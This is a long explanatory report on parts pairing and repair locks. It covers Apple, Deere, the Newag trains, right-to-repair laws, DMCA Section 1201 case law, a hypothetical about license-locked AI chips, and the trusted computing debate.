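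Later phones have mostly lost functions instead of stopping work entirely. From the iPhone XS onward, a phone with a battery Apple hadn't approved no longer reported the battery's health. Changing the screen turned off True Tone, which adjusts the display's colors to the light in the room. In 2021, changing an iPhone 13's screen also disabled Face ID, the face recognition that unlocks the phone, although the face sensor is a separate part. Repairers could avoid this only by moving a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one under a microscope. After complaints, Apple removed the Face ID restriction with a software update.

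Even Apple's own parts needed approval. A shop that bought a screen from Apple had to contact the company after fitting it so that Apple could pair the screen remotely. Shops generally couldn't get approval for parts from scrapped phones.

Apple announced in April 2024 that it would accept used genuine parts in repairs, starting with the iPhone 15. Oregon's governor had signed the first state ban on parts pairing two weeks earlier. Apple said its engineers had been working on the change for two years, so the law may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to make the change.

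The tool for this, Repair Assistant, arrived with iOS 18 that September. After the owner fits the part and opens the phone's settings, the phone downloads the part's measurements from Apple. Apple also promised to let True Tone work as well as it can on other companies' screens, and to show the health of other companies' batteries with a note that Apple can't verify the figure.

Apple's server still has to supply the data. Apple also tightened one rule, so Repair Assistant won't configure a part from a phone locked to someone else's account without that person's password.

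### The software only dealers had

A large Deere tractor or combine can contain 20 or more controllers, small computers that run functions such as the engine. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, a technician who replaces a failed controller has to download a file from Deere's server and install it on the new one. Replacing some of the sensors and valves that work with the controller requires the same step. Only a program called Full-Function Service ADVISOR could do this, and Deere licensed it only to its authorized dealers.

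Farmers and independent shops could license a weaker version, which cost $3,160 for the first year and couldn't program a controller. The FTC quoted a Deere employee who expected the price to put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available." According to the FTC, Deere maintained that this version was all it had promised in its repair agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation.

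These were allegations, and Deere called the lawsuit baseless. According to Raza's (2026) Associated Press report, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, Deere argued that it could not monopolize repair services because it doesn't provide them. The dealers are mostly separate businesses, but Deere sells them parts. The FTC alleged that dealers almost always fit Deere's parts, while farmers and independent shops often use cheaper ones. A Deere executive had remarked that the company could control which parts went on a machine once it was in the shop.

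Deere didn't have to lock every repair to win most of the repair business. Suppose an independent mechanic charges $400 for a job and a dealer charges $600. If the mechanic finds that the job needs dealer software, the farmer pays both. Calling the mechanic first therefore costs, on average, $400 plus $600 times the chance that the job needs dealer software. If that chance is above one in three, the farmer does better to call the dealer first, so the dealer also gets repairs that the mechanic could have done.

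Farmers had little way of judging how likely a fault was to need a dealer. The FTC examined 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve and found that just 185 (6%) came with a message telling the owner to contact one. A Deere witness said the company kept no list of the codes customers could resolve, and that compiling one would take a team of specialists.

That weakens Kodak's argument that competition for the first sale protects buyers, because a farmer comparing tractors can't account for locked repairs if even the manufacturer doesn't know which ones are locked.

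### Do the makers' reasons hold up?

Manufacturers say they pair parts mainly to protect biometric security, deter theft and keep devices safe. In *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress on repair restrictions in general, the FTC found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications. That finding is too broad for some parts.

Biometric security is a good reason to pair a face or fingerprint sensor. If a phone accepted any sensor, a thief might fit one that replayed a recorded scan, so Apple gives the sensor and the phone's security processor a shared key. That reason doesn't apply to a battery, which isn't used to identify anyone. Apple's reversal on the iPhone 13 suggests that security didn't require disabling Face ID after a screen replacement either. Its fix for Error 53 also showed that it could protect owners by switching off the untrusted sensor and leaving the rest of the phone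 working.

Theft is a reasonable concern too, since thieves can sell a locked phone for parts. Apple introduced Activation Lock, which ties a whole phone to its owner's account, in September 2013. Over the next six months, iPhone robberies fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London, according to figures published by New York's attorney general. Extending the lock to parts could plausibly reduce theft too, though good evidence for parts alone is lacking. To do this, the phone only needs to reject parts from phones that are still locked to an account. Before 2024, Apple's pairing also penalized parts that nobody had stolen, including new ones from other manufacturers. The narrower rule still blocks some legitimately obtained parts, because recyclers receive many phones whose owners forgot to sign out.

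A badly made battery can catch fire, which gives Apple a reason to warn the owner. But hiding the battery's health reading doesn't make the phone safer, and a serial number shows where a battery came from, not its condition.

Deere cited safety and emissions, arguing that wider access could let people tamper with pollution controls. The FTC called this a pretext and quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet" against repair laws. The design of the dealer software is better evidence for the FTC's claim than the quotation. The software installs Deere's file, which a technician can neither change nor read the source code of. A farmer with the same program could therefore reinstall the approved software on a tractor but could not use the program to write a version that pollutes more.

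### The trains that stopped at rival workshops

Several Impuls trains made by Newag would not start after SPS, a Polish maintenance company, serviced them. Trains of this type had been failing after servicing as early as 2021, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023). Passenger services were suffering, so an SPS employee searched online for Polish hackers and found a group called Dragon Sector.

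The group's researchers spent two months on the trains and got them running. Other operators then asked for help, and Dragon Sector examined 29 vehicles for ten organizations. Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers, said they were confident that Newag had acted deliberately, as Railway Supply reported. The group said it had found several kinds of lock, which differed from train to train:

- A train that had stood idle for more than ten days would not move again.
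- Some trains held the map coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors, and locked themselves after spending at least ten days at one of them.
- One train also locked itself if somebody replaced a certain component, which it recognized by serial number.
- One reported a compressor fault on particular dates, although the compressor was fine.
- Another function was meant to stop a train after 1 million kilometers, according to RAILTARGET.

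The researchers also found that pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab would release some of the locks.

Only the serial number check is parts pairing in the strict sense. The location lock restricted repair further, because it could stop a train even if a rival had repaired it entirely with Newag's own parts. It required no new equipment, since the trains already had satellite positioning for other purposes.

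Newag denied installing any such locks. It accused SPS of inventing a conspiracy to excuse its failure to complete the repairs, and said the hackers had interfered with the trains and endangered safety. SPS had paid for the original investigation and had an interest in the result. Still, Dragon Sector reported similar code in trains belonging to operators that had no part in the dispute, which is hard to explain if the problem was just poor repair work by SPS.

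Newag's account has also shifted. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, reported that the company conceded that the researchers did not modify the trains' software. The concession undermines the claim that they made the trains unsafe and makes it harder to blame them for the locks. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* reports, citing iFixit, that Newag has argued both that the researchers changed the software and that they didn't.

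Newag has sued SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector in two courts, seeking about $1.7 million for copyright infringement and unfair competition in one case and $1.36 million for unfair competition and damage to its reputation in the other. The copyright case opened on August 28, 2024. SPS responded by preparing a claim for an apology and for losses from idle trains. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors both took up the matter, according to Krechetov and Savenkova in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*.

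As of December 2026, no court appears to have given a final judgment in either of Newag's suits, and neither public body appears to have published a final finding. The researchers, who found the locks in 2022, have been defendants for more than two years.

### Laws against pairing

Oregon's law, signed on March 27, 2024, still lets manufacturers identify parts by serial number but limits how they may use that information. They may not use pairing to stop an owner or independent shop from installing a working part, even one the manufacturer hasn't approved. They also may not use it to "reduce the functionality or performance" of the device, or to display misleading warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss. The ban covers consumer electronics made after January 1, 2025.

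Apple's John Perry told Oregon legislators that the bill would force manufacturers to accept parts of unknown origin. Google, which also makes phones, supported the bill.

| Law | What it covers | Rule on parts pairing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon (2024) | consumer electronics | may not block parts, reduce functions or give misleading warnings | in force since January 2025; state penalties begin in July 2027 |
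| Colorado (2023) | farm equipment | no separate ban, but makers must supply repair software and tools | in force since January 2024 |
| Colorado (2024) | most other digital equipment | similar to Oregon's | in force since January 2026 |
| Washington (2025) | consumer electronics | similar to Oregon's | in force since January 2026 |
| New York (2022), Minnesota and California (2023) | mainly consumer electronics | no ban, but makers must supply parts, tools and manuals | in force |
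| EU repair directive (2024) | listed products that consumers buy | may not impede repair without a legitimate reason | applies since July 31, 2026, through national laws |

The EU directive forbids "contractual clauses, hardware or software techniques that impede the repair" of the products it lists. It protects independent repairers who use second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet safety and other legal requirements. But manufacturers can justify a restriction by "legitimate and objective factors", including intellectual property, and courts have yet to settle how much this exception allows. Since June 2025, a separate EU regulation has required phone makers that pair parts to give professional repairers the software they need to make a replacement part work fully.

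Most of these laws would not help the owner of a data center. Oregon's and Washington's cover consumer products, and New York's excludes equipment sold only to businesses or governments. Minnesota's exempts information technology meant for critical infrastructure. The EU directive lists servers, but it applies to goods bought by consumers, who buy few servers. Colorado's 2024 law is the main exception. It has no general exclusion for business equipment, so it could matter for server processors that work only on one maker's boards.

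Several of the laws also have exceptions for security. New York doesn't require manufacturers to provide passwords or other ways to override security features, and California excludes alarm systems. US copyright law also has exemptions for owners who bypass a lock to make a repair.

### What Deere agreed to

The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the next month. On July 31, 2025, Deere launched Operations Center PRO Service, which it says lets anyone reprogram its machines (John Deere's *Repair Your Equipment. Your Way. Get the Facts*).

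The two sides settled on July 8, 2026. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Deere must offer owners and independent shops repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms. The tools must cover replacing and programming controllers, which the FTC described in its announcement as "pairing" new electronic parts with the equipment. Deere must also release future tools to everyone once more than half of its US dealer locations have them, and must instruct dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. The order lasts ten years, and Deere neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

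The order leaves pairing in place but widens access to the programming tool. A new controller still needs a file from Deere, and the farmer still needs a license for Deere's program. Deere has until December 31, 2026, to let people program controllers offline. Some engines come from another, unnamed company, and Deere must get that company's approval before sharing the programming tools for them, so a farmer's access can depend on a second manufacturer.

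The order also deals with theft without reserving repairs for dealers. The program must let users reset electronic locks and immobilizers when a repair requires it, but it checks who they are and whether they are authorized to see the machine's details. Deere may require an independent shop to get the owner's consent.

The order becomes legally binding when the judge signs it, though Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, had voted against filing the suit, partly because he thought it disrupted talks that could have helped farmers sooner. Lipton (2026) writes in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* that supporters of repair rights welcomed the settlement but questioned why the government had not gone to trial. A trial might have established whether withholding repair software breaks antitrust law. The settlement binds only Deere, and a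 separate lawsuit over its construction and forestry machines continues, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*.

Farmers had brought their own class action against Deere. In April 2026, Deere agreed to settle it for $99 million and a promise to provide repair tools for ten years, again without admitting wrongdoing. The two sides later agreed that the promise covers the same tools as the FTC order. Judge Iain Johnston gave the amended settlement preliminary approval in August. Objections were due by December 4, and he will hold a fairness hearing on January 19, 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

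One objector, Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff Jared Wilson, considers the compensation inadequate. He says the farmers' lawyers removed him as a class representative after he opposed the deal (DTN's *Farmer Fights Deere's $99M Settlement* (2026)). The fund comes to less than $500 for each of the more than 200,000 class members, before legal fees.

### Has repair become cheaper?

The best estimate of what Deere's restrictions cost farmers comes from the class action. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes press coverage of a court document that put the settlement at 26% to 53% of what farmers had been overcharged. If those percentages refer to the whole $99 million, the overcharge since 2018 was roughly $190 million to $380 million, or about $900 to $1,900 per class member. The lawyers seeking court approval of the deal had a reason to make the settlement look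 large relative to the losses.

According to the FTC, Deere dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour for labor in 2024, and Deere's own analysis found that independent shops were cheaper on average in all but two states. Part of the price difference may reflect dealers' training and equipment, so opening up the software might not remove all of it.

There isn't yet good evidence that the new laws have lowered prices. Oregon's ban covers only devices made since 2025, many of which were under warranty until recently, and the state can't penalize anyone until next July. Apple's change should make salvaged screens and cameras more useful to repair shops, but nobody seems to have measured what customers now pay.

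Deere's PRO Service predates the settlements. At launch, its price started at $195 a year per machine, about the cost of 1 to 1.5 hours of dealer labor. A year later it had about a thousand daily users, by Deere's count, while farmers in the United States own some 1.8 million Deere machines. A Wired reporter quoted by Tsai thought Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it. Daily use also understates its reach, since most farmers would open it only when something had broken.

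## Can a vendor sue people who break its locks?

In the United States, a vendor can sue an owner who breaks a lock and anyone who supplied the tools, usually under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Congress passed it in 1998 mainly to stop piracy of films, music and software, but vendors soon used it to protect locks on printers and garage door openers. The results have depended on the court. Some judges have required a link between breaking the lock and infringing a copyright, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, does not. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all have their headquarters in California.

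### What Section 1201 forbids

The statute, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, prohibits circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. Circumvention means getting past a technical lock without the copyright owner's permission, for example by decrypting a file or disabling a password check. Even a weak lock counts if people normally need a key, password or process that the copyright owner has approved to access the work.

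Section 1201 separately bans making, importing, selling or providing a tool or service if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. The section also bans tools for defeating locks that prevent copying or other infringement, but it doesn't ban using them, because the infringement was already illegal.

A graphics card's firmware is a copyrighted work, though the card itself is not, so vendors can argue that a lock on the card controls access to the firmware. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes the worry that copyright owners would use such arguments to extend their control to durable goods and the markets for parts.

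Vendors have the best case when the lock keeps people from reading or running software. NVIDIA's data center clause is a contract term, so a company that ignores it doesn't circumvent a lock. A blown fuse disables a circuit, and copyright doesn't cover what a circuit does. Someone who forged an Intel On Demand license would also be turning on a circuit, though Intel could argue that this gave access to code inside the processor.

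Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can order the defendant to stop and order the offending devices destroyed. The vendor can claim its losses and the defendant's profits, or choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device. A data center that unlocked 10,000 chips could owe $2 million to $25 million if the court counted each chip separately. The court may triple the award for a repeat violation within three years, or reduce it for someone who had no reason to know the act was illegal.

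Willful violations for financial gain are also crimes, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offense and ten for a later one. In 2022 Gary Bowser received a 40-month sentence for his part in Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for playing pirated games on consoles such as the Nintendo Switch.

### Exceptions for compatibility and research

Section 1201 lets a lawful user of a program break its lock to learn how to make an independently written program work with it. The user may also build tools for this purpose and share them. The maker of a rival driver could use this exception, but an owner who only wants a faster chip has no independent program to connect.

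Another exception covers security testing. The owner or operator of the computer must authorize the test, so a data center can permit one on its own chips without asking the manufacturer. But the sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. A tester who found a way around a license check could help fix the flaw, but the exception wouldn't cover leaving the chip unlocked.

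Other exceptions cover encryption research and authorized government work. Another lets people disable a function that secretly collects information about their online activities. It probably wouldn't help a data center turn off location verification, because it protects information about people, not the location of a company's chips.

### Toner cartridges

Lexmark, the printer maker in the Sixth Circuit case *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004), sold discounted toner cartridges to businesses that agreed to use them once and return them. The printer and a microchip on the cartridge each calculated a code, and the printer would not work if the codes didn't match. Static Control sold cartridge refillers a replacement chip that passed this check.

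Lexmark owned the copyright in two programs. One, on the cartridge, estimated how much toner was left and took up only 37 or 55 bytes, depending on the model. The other was much larger and ran the printer. Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to both programs, and a trial court ordered Static Control to stop selling its chip while the case continued.

The appeals court lifted that order. It held that the check didn't control access to the printer program, because anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read and copy the code from its memory. The court also distinguished the program from a film on a DVD, because playing the DVD shows the viewer a copyrighted work, while running the program only moves paper and turns motors.

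A company in Lexmark's position could respond by encrypting its printer program. Judge Gilbert Merritt foresaw this and wrote separately that vendors shouldn't be able to create monopolies by "tweaking the facts of this case". He would have required Lexmark to show that Static Control broke the lock to pirate a copyrighted work. Otherwise, he warned, carmakers could use lockout chips to control the whole market for replacement parts. The other two judges did not adopt his test, so the decision gives less protection against vendors that encrypt their code.

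### Garage doors

Chamberlain made garage door openers with remote controls that sent a different code each time. A copyrighted program in the opener checked the code. Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the doors anyway, according to Mondaq's *Circumvention Provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. Chamberlain sued Skylink under the act's ban on circumvention tools.

Skylink won in the Federal Circuit's *The Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Techs* (2004). The court held that Section 1201 forbids only access with a "reasonable relationship" to the protections of copyright law, in a passage quoted in Kerr's *Federal Circuit on the DMCA*. Homeowners had bought the opener and had a right to use its software, so a remote that helped them do so did not threaten Chamberlain's copyright.

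The court worried that, under Chamberlain's argument, any manufacturer could put a scrap of copyrighted code in its product, add a trivial lock, and then forbid customers to use a competitor's accessories. But Chamberlain had never told its customers that they could use only its own remotes, so the court did not decide what would happen if a contract had forbidden other brands. Chipmakers that attach license terms to their software could argue that their position is different.

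### Tape libraries

The Federal Circuit's *Storage Technology Corporation v. Custom Hardware Engineering & Consulting, Inc.* (2005) concerned equipment much closer to what an AI data center uses. StorageTek sold large tape libraries, in which a robot arm fetched data cartridges. Customers owned the machines but only licensed the software. The license excluded the maintenance code, although StorageTek installed it on every machine and the library could not start without it.

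Custom Hardware, an independent repair company, needed the error messages that this code produced. StorageTek had protected them with a password system called GetKey. Custom Hardware first used a device that tried passwords until one worked, then switched to one that imitated a signal from the library's management computer. StorageTek sued, and a trial court temporarily barred Custom Hardware from getting past GetKey.

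The appeals court lifted that order too, by two votes to one. It first found that Custom Hardware had probably not infringed StorageTek's copyright. Starting the library copied the software into memory, but US law lets a machine's owner authorize such a copy for maintenance or repair. Using the maintenance code may have broken StorageTek's license, but the court said that breaking a license is different from infringing copyright. In its analogy, someone who may copy a book once but has promised not to read the last ten pages would break the promise by reading them, but would not infringe the copyright.

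The judges then applied the rule from *Chamberlain*. They added that even if starting the machine had infringed the copyright, the repair company's device did not cause the copying, because the software loaded into memory at every start with or without the device. GetKey protected StorageTek's repair business, which copyright law does not give a company a right to control.

Vendors could avoid parts of this decision. The court said StorageTek could have written a license that explicitly barred outsiders from starting the machines. It also suggested that the repair exception would not have covered a separate diagnostic program that the library didn't need in order to start.

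### The court that requires no infringement

The Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010) dealt with Glider, a bot that played the early levels of *World of Warcraft* for its users. Blizzard introduced Warden, a program that scanned players' computers before they connected to its servers and again during play. Warden blocked or disconnected players it caught using a bot. MDY changed Glider to avoid detection and sold about 120,000 licenses for $3.5 million.

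MDY would probably have won on the circumvention claim too under the Federal Circuit's rule, because Glider's users had not infringed Blizzard's copyright. The Ninth Circuit instead held that Section 1201 gives copyright owners a new right to stop people from bypassing access controls, whether or not infringement follows. It found MDY liable for supplying a tool that bypassed Warden.

The judges relied mainly on the statute's wording. The ban on tools for defeating copy protection mentions "a right of a copyright owner", while the ban on circumventing access controls mentions only a protected work. The statute's examples of circumvention, such as decrypting a work, don't necessarily infringe copyright. The exemption process also supports this reading, because it exists to help people who want to make noninfringing uses, and they would rarely need an exemption if the ban covered only circumvention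 linked to infringement.

The Federal Circuit also relied on the statute's text. Section 1201 states that it does not affect defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use, and a ban that blocked lawful uses would make those defenses much less useful. The Ninth Circuit reads the individual clauses better, but the Federal Circuit better explains what Congress was trying to do, because nothing suggests that Congress meant to regulate garage door remotes. The US Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

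Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, Blizzard won only for the live experience of the game world, which players could reach only through its servers. It lost on the game's code, images and sounds because players had them on their own hard drives and could reach them without passing Warden. A device may therefore fall outside the rule if its owner can freely read its code and the device offers no comparable experience to protect.

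MDY also raised the exception for compatible programs too late. The Ninth Circuit noted in its amended opinion of February 2011 that MDY first made the argument when it asked for a rehearing, and the court declined to consider it.

Chip vendors have an advantage if they can sue at home in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decision binds trial courts. The Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals and follows regional law on other subjects, so its two decisions are persuasive elsewhere but not binding.

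In *MGE UPS Systems v. GE Consumer and Industrial* (2010), a Texas case, a maker of backup power systems protected its service software with a plug-in key that expired. Employees of a rival service company used a copy that somebody had already altered to run without the key. The Fifth Circuit held that using software after someone else has broken the lock is not circumvention, although it can still infringe copyright.

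### Patents run out when the product is sold

Lexmark later tried using patent law against companies that refilled its cartridges. It still sold cheaper cartridges on condition that customers use them once and not resell them. Impression Products bought empty ones in the United States and abroad, then refilled and resold them.

The Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark in 2017 by seven votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc*. It held that selling the cartridges ended Lexmark's patent rights in them, even when the sale took place abroad. Chief Justice John Roberts gave the example of a shop that repairs and sells used cars, which could hardly do business if every company that made a part kept its patent rights.

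Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) notes that the Court left vendors free to try to enforce post-sale restrictions by contract, though this can be difficult. A contract generally binds only the customer who agreed to it, not a company that later buys the used product.

The decision does not require a vendor to remove a lock or help anyone get past it. A chip's owner may have the right under patent law to run it at full speed but still lack the signed firmware to do so. The rule applies only after a sale, so a vendor could keep more control by leasing its chips.

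### Is an unlocking program free speech?

In 2016 the cryptographer Matthew Green and the hardware engineer Andrew Huang challenged Section 1201 as a violation of the First Amendment right to free speech. Green wanted to publish a book on computer security that would include code for getting past locks. Huang wanted to sell a device for recording and editing protected video.

They lost two appeals in *Green v. Department of Justice*. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington refused to stop the government from enforcing Section 1201 against Huang. It accepted that code can be speech but held that the law targets what the code does, not what it expresses. The government had conceded that Green could publish his book, so he faced no real threat of prosecution. In 2024 the court rejected the argument that Section 1201 is unconstitutional as a whole.

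A researcher who publishes an article explaining how a chip's license check fails faces much less legal risk than a company that sells a program to disable the check. Publishing working code with the article carries a risk somewhere in between.

### Exemptions every three years

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention. The 2024 round renewed exemptions for repairing consumer devices, vehicles (including tractors) and medical equipment. It also added one for food equipment in shops and restaurants, including the soft-serve ice cream machines at fast food chains.

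iFixit and the advocacy group Public Knowledge had asked for much more. Their proposal covered commercial and industrial equipment in general, with business computing systems among the examples, but the Copyright Office did not think they had shown that such varied machines faced the same problem. A data center therefore has no general exemption for repairing its servers.

Even a broader repair exemption might not cover bypassing a lock after a license expires. The exemptions define repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, and a chip designed to stop without a license still meets those specifications when it stops.

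An exemption also protects only the person who breaks the lock. Under the statute, it is no defense against the separate ban on tools. A farmer may get past a lock to repair a tractor, but a company that sells the farmer the necessary program can still be sued, and a mechanic who does the work for a fee may be providing a forbidden service. Few farmers can write the program themselves, so the exemption is of little use to most of them unless somebody takes the legal risk of supplying the program. Congress gave the Librarian no power to make exceptions to the ban on tools.

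The 2024 exemptions run until October 2027. The Copyright Office began the last round about sixteen months before the decision, so on the same schedule the next one would have opened in mid-2026. Manufacturers can also challenge exemptions in court. Medical equipment makers sued over an exemption for repairing their machines, and in 2024 an appeals court held that judges can review the Librarian's decisions as they review other federal rules.

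### Europe and Canada

The EU protects locks on computer programs less strictly than locks on films and music. Its Software Directive requires countries to act against people who distribute tools whose "sole intended purpose" is to get past a program's protection, or who hold them for commercial purposes. It does not require countries to ban circumvention itself. A tool with a real second use could therefore be legal in Europe even if it would fail the American test, which is based on a tool's main purpose.

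For other works, such as films, EU countries must also forbid circumvention itself. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied these stricter rules to game consoles because games contain images and sound as well as code. But it held that the law protects a lock only if it is a proportionate way to prevent infringement, and told national courts to look at how people use circumvention tools. That gives a European owner an argument much like the one in *Chamberlain*.

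The same court ruled in *Sony v. Datel* (2024) that a cheat program did not infringe the copyright in a game's code by changing values in the console's working memory while the game ran. That reasoning might protect an owner who fooled a chip's license check by changing a stored date, but probably not one who installed altered firmware, because that involves copying and changing the program. Newag's pending copyright suit over its trains could show how a Polish court treats such questions.

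Canada changed its Copyright Act in November 2024 through two bills. One allows people to bypass a lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a product. The other allows them to bypass a lock to make a program work with other devices and components, which could help companies that make compatible equipment. Neither exception is limited to consumer goods or needs renewing every three years. But the repair amendment does not clearly permit anyone to sell tools for bypassing locks, so Canadian owners may have the same difficulty as American farmers.

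### Recent suits over hardware

Vendors still win most clearly in cases about game consoles. In September 2025, Ryan Daly, whose business Modded Hardware sold altered Switch consoles and devices for playing copied games, agreed to a $2 million judgment in Nintendo's favor. The case would probably have come out the same way under either court's rule, because a console lock protects games that people would otherwise copy. It gives little guidance on a lock that only slows down the owner's own computing.

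No vendor appears to have brought a Section 1201 case over an AI chip. NiceHash restored the full mining speed of NVIDIA's gaming cards, and NVIDIA doesn't seem to have sued over that either.

### An expired license on an AI chip

Suppose an American company buys 1,000 AI chips outright. Each chip needs a new signed operating license every 90 days, and without one the firmware makes the chip run very slowly. The vendor raises its renewal fee, the company refuses to pay, and the licenses expire. An engineer at the company then finds a way to make the firmware skip the license check, and the company continues using the chips for its own work.

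The outcome would depend largely on whether the chip's owner can read the firmware without a valid license.

| Line of cases | Owner can read the firmware; the check only slows the chip | Firmware stays encrypted without a license |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexmark* | company probably wins | uncertain |
| *Chamberlain* and *StorageTek* | company probably wins, unless it infringes copyright by altering the firmware | same |
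| *MDY* | company probably wins | vendor probably wins |

Under *Lexmark*, a check that leaves the code readable does not control access to it. If the vendor encrypted the firmware, a company that broke the lock would have to rely on the court's other argument, that running the program produces no copyrighted work. Judge Merritt would have protected the company either way, since it had no interest in pirating the firmware.

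Under the Federal Circuit's decisions, the engineer's method matters. Feeding the chip a false date would resemble Custom Hardware's imitation of the signal, and would require no new copy of the firmware. Installing altered firmware would mean copying and changing a copyrighted program. The law allows the owner of a copy to adapt it in order to use it, but under *Vernor* the company probably wouldn't count as the owner of its copy.

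The vendor could also write the firmware license to end when the operating license did, and then argue that each restart made an illegal copy. The company could cite *StorageTek* in response, because the firmware would load at every start whether or not anyone had bypassed the check.

In California, the vendor would not need to show infringement. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that an access control can revoke access after granting it, as an expiring license does. But the vendor would have to show that the license check controlled access to a copyrighted work, not just to the chip's computing power. It could improve its chances by designing the chip to decrypt essential firmware only after finding a valid license. That would probably cost little, and the customer might not notice the difference until a dispute arose.

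Why the license expired could also matter. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit suggested that someone who keeps using licensed software without making the required payments may be infringing copyright, because payment is central to every commercial license. That helps a vendor whose customer has not paid, but it would not help if the customer had paid in full and the license had expired because a regulator refused to renew it.

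If the vendor won, the company would owe $200,000 to $2.5 million, assuming each chip counted as one act of circumvention. A business that sold the engineer's method to others would face claims under the ban on circumvention tools. Someone who bought the unlocked chips secondhand could cite the Texas case to argue that they had not circumvented anything. The vendor could also sue the original buyer for breach of contract, whether or not its Section 1201 claim succeeded.

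### If a law required the lock

A law requiring chips to have operating licenses would not, on its own, turn the license check into an access control under Section 1201. Courts would still ask whether the check protected a copyrighted work, and some would also ask whether bypassing it was connected to infringement. Section 1201 would also be a poor way to enforce the licensing rule, because it forbids only circumvention that the copyright owner has not authorized, and a vendor could authorize its customers to remove the check. A government would therefore need its own penalty for removal, as export control law already has for illegal shipments.

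Such a penalty would weaken the owner's defenses against the vendor. The exceptions for security testing and for sharing tools for compatible programs do not apply if the testing or sharing violates another law. A researcher who could lawfully test a voluntary license check might lose that protection if Congress made removing the check illegal without exempting research. The vendor could still bring its own claim over an unpaid fee, because Section 1201 does not stop a company from using a legally required lock for commercial purposes.

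Congress did include limits of that kind when it required a lock in video recorders. Section 1201 gave manufacturers 18 months to make new VHS recorders respond to a signal that spoiled copies of protected recordings. It allowed film and television companies to put the signal on rented or purchased tapes and pay-per-view programs, for example, but not to use it to stop people from recording ordinary broadcasts. A company that broke this rule faced the same $200 to $2,500 in damages as someone who broke a lock.

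## Have security features been used for commercial lock-in?

Companies have used security features for commercial lock-in, though less often than critics predicted. HP's printers block rival ink, and some banking apps won't run on phones that fail a check controlled by Google. HP and Google both cite security. But security chips in personal computers mostly haven't given software companies the control that critics expected, and Intel gave up its power to approve certain programs after Linux developers refused to support the arrangement. These cases are the closest available test of how vendors would use governance features in AI chips.

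### The trusted computing dispute

In the early 2000s a consortium that included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD promoted a security chip for PCs, now called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip stores secret keys and records fingerprints of the software the computer loads at start-up. It can seal data so that only the same software on the same computer can open it. It can also sign a report of the fingerprints, which is called attestation.

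In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson (2003) expected the chip to serve vendors at owners' expense. He reasoned that a software company is worth about what it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors, so a company with few new customers left to win grows by making it harder for existing ones to leave. A law firm could move from Microsoft Office to a rival by installing the new program, training its staff and converting its files. If a thousand clients had sent it sealed documents, it would also need permission from each of them. Owners could turn the chip off, but they would then lose the keys to their own files, and Anderson thought this might be intolerable by 2008.

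David Safford of IBM Research had already replied to an earlier version of the FAQ in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He pointed out that the chip only answers requests and can't control what the computer runs. The lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers that Anderson described did not exist in the specification. Owners could disable the chip, and on IBM's machines they could unplug it. A chip meant for copy protection would also need to resist an owner with laboratory tools, and this one had little protection against that. Anderson's 2003 version describes the chip as a passive monitor, which is closer to Safford's account, though Anderson attributed the change to a new design.

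Safford was right about the chip, but Anderson was mainly worried about what other companies would demand from people who had one, and the specification couldn't determine that.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took a position between them. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he agreed that the hardware would not stop anyone from running any program and that it could protect keys from intruders. He objected to attestation, in which the chip provides a signed, truthful report of the software in use. When a bank's website required Microsoft's browser, customers could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, and attestation would end that. Supporters of the chip answered that nobody had to supply a report, but Schoen thought people would have little choice once the services they needed asked for one.

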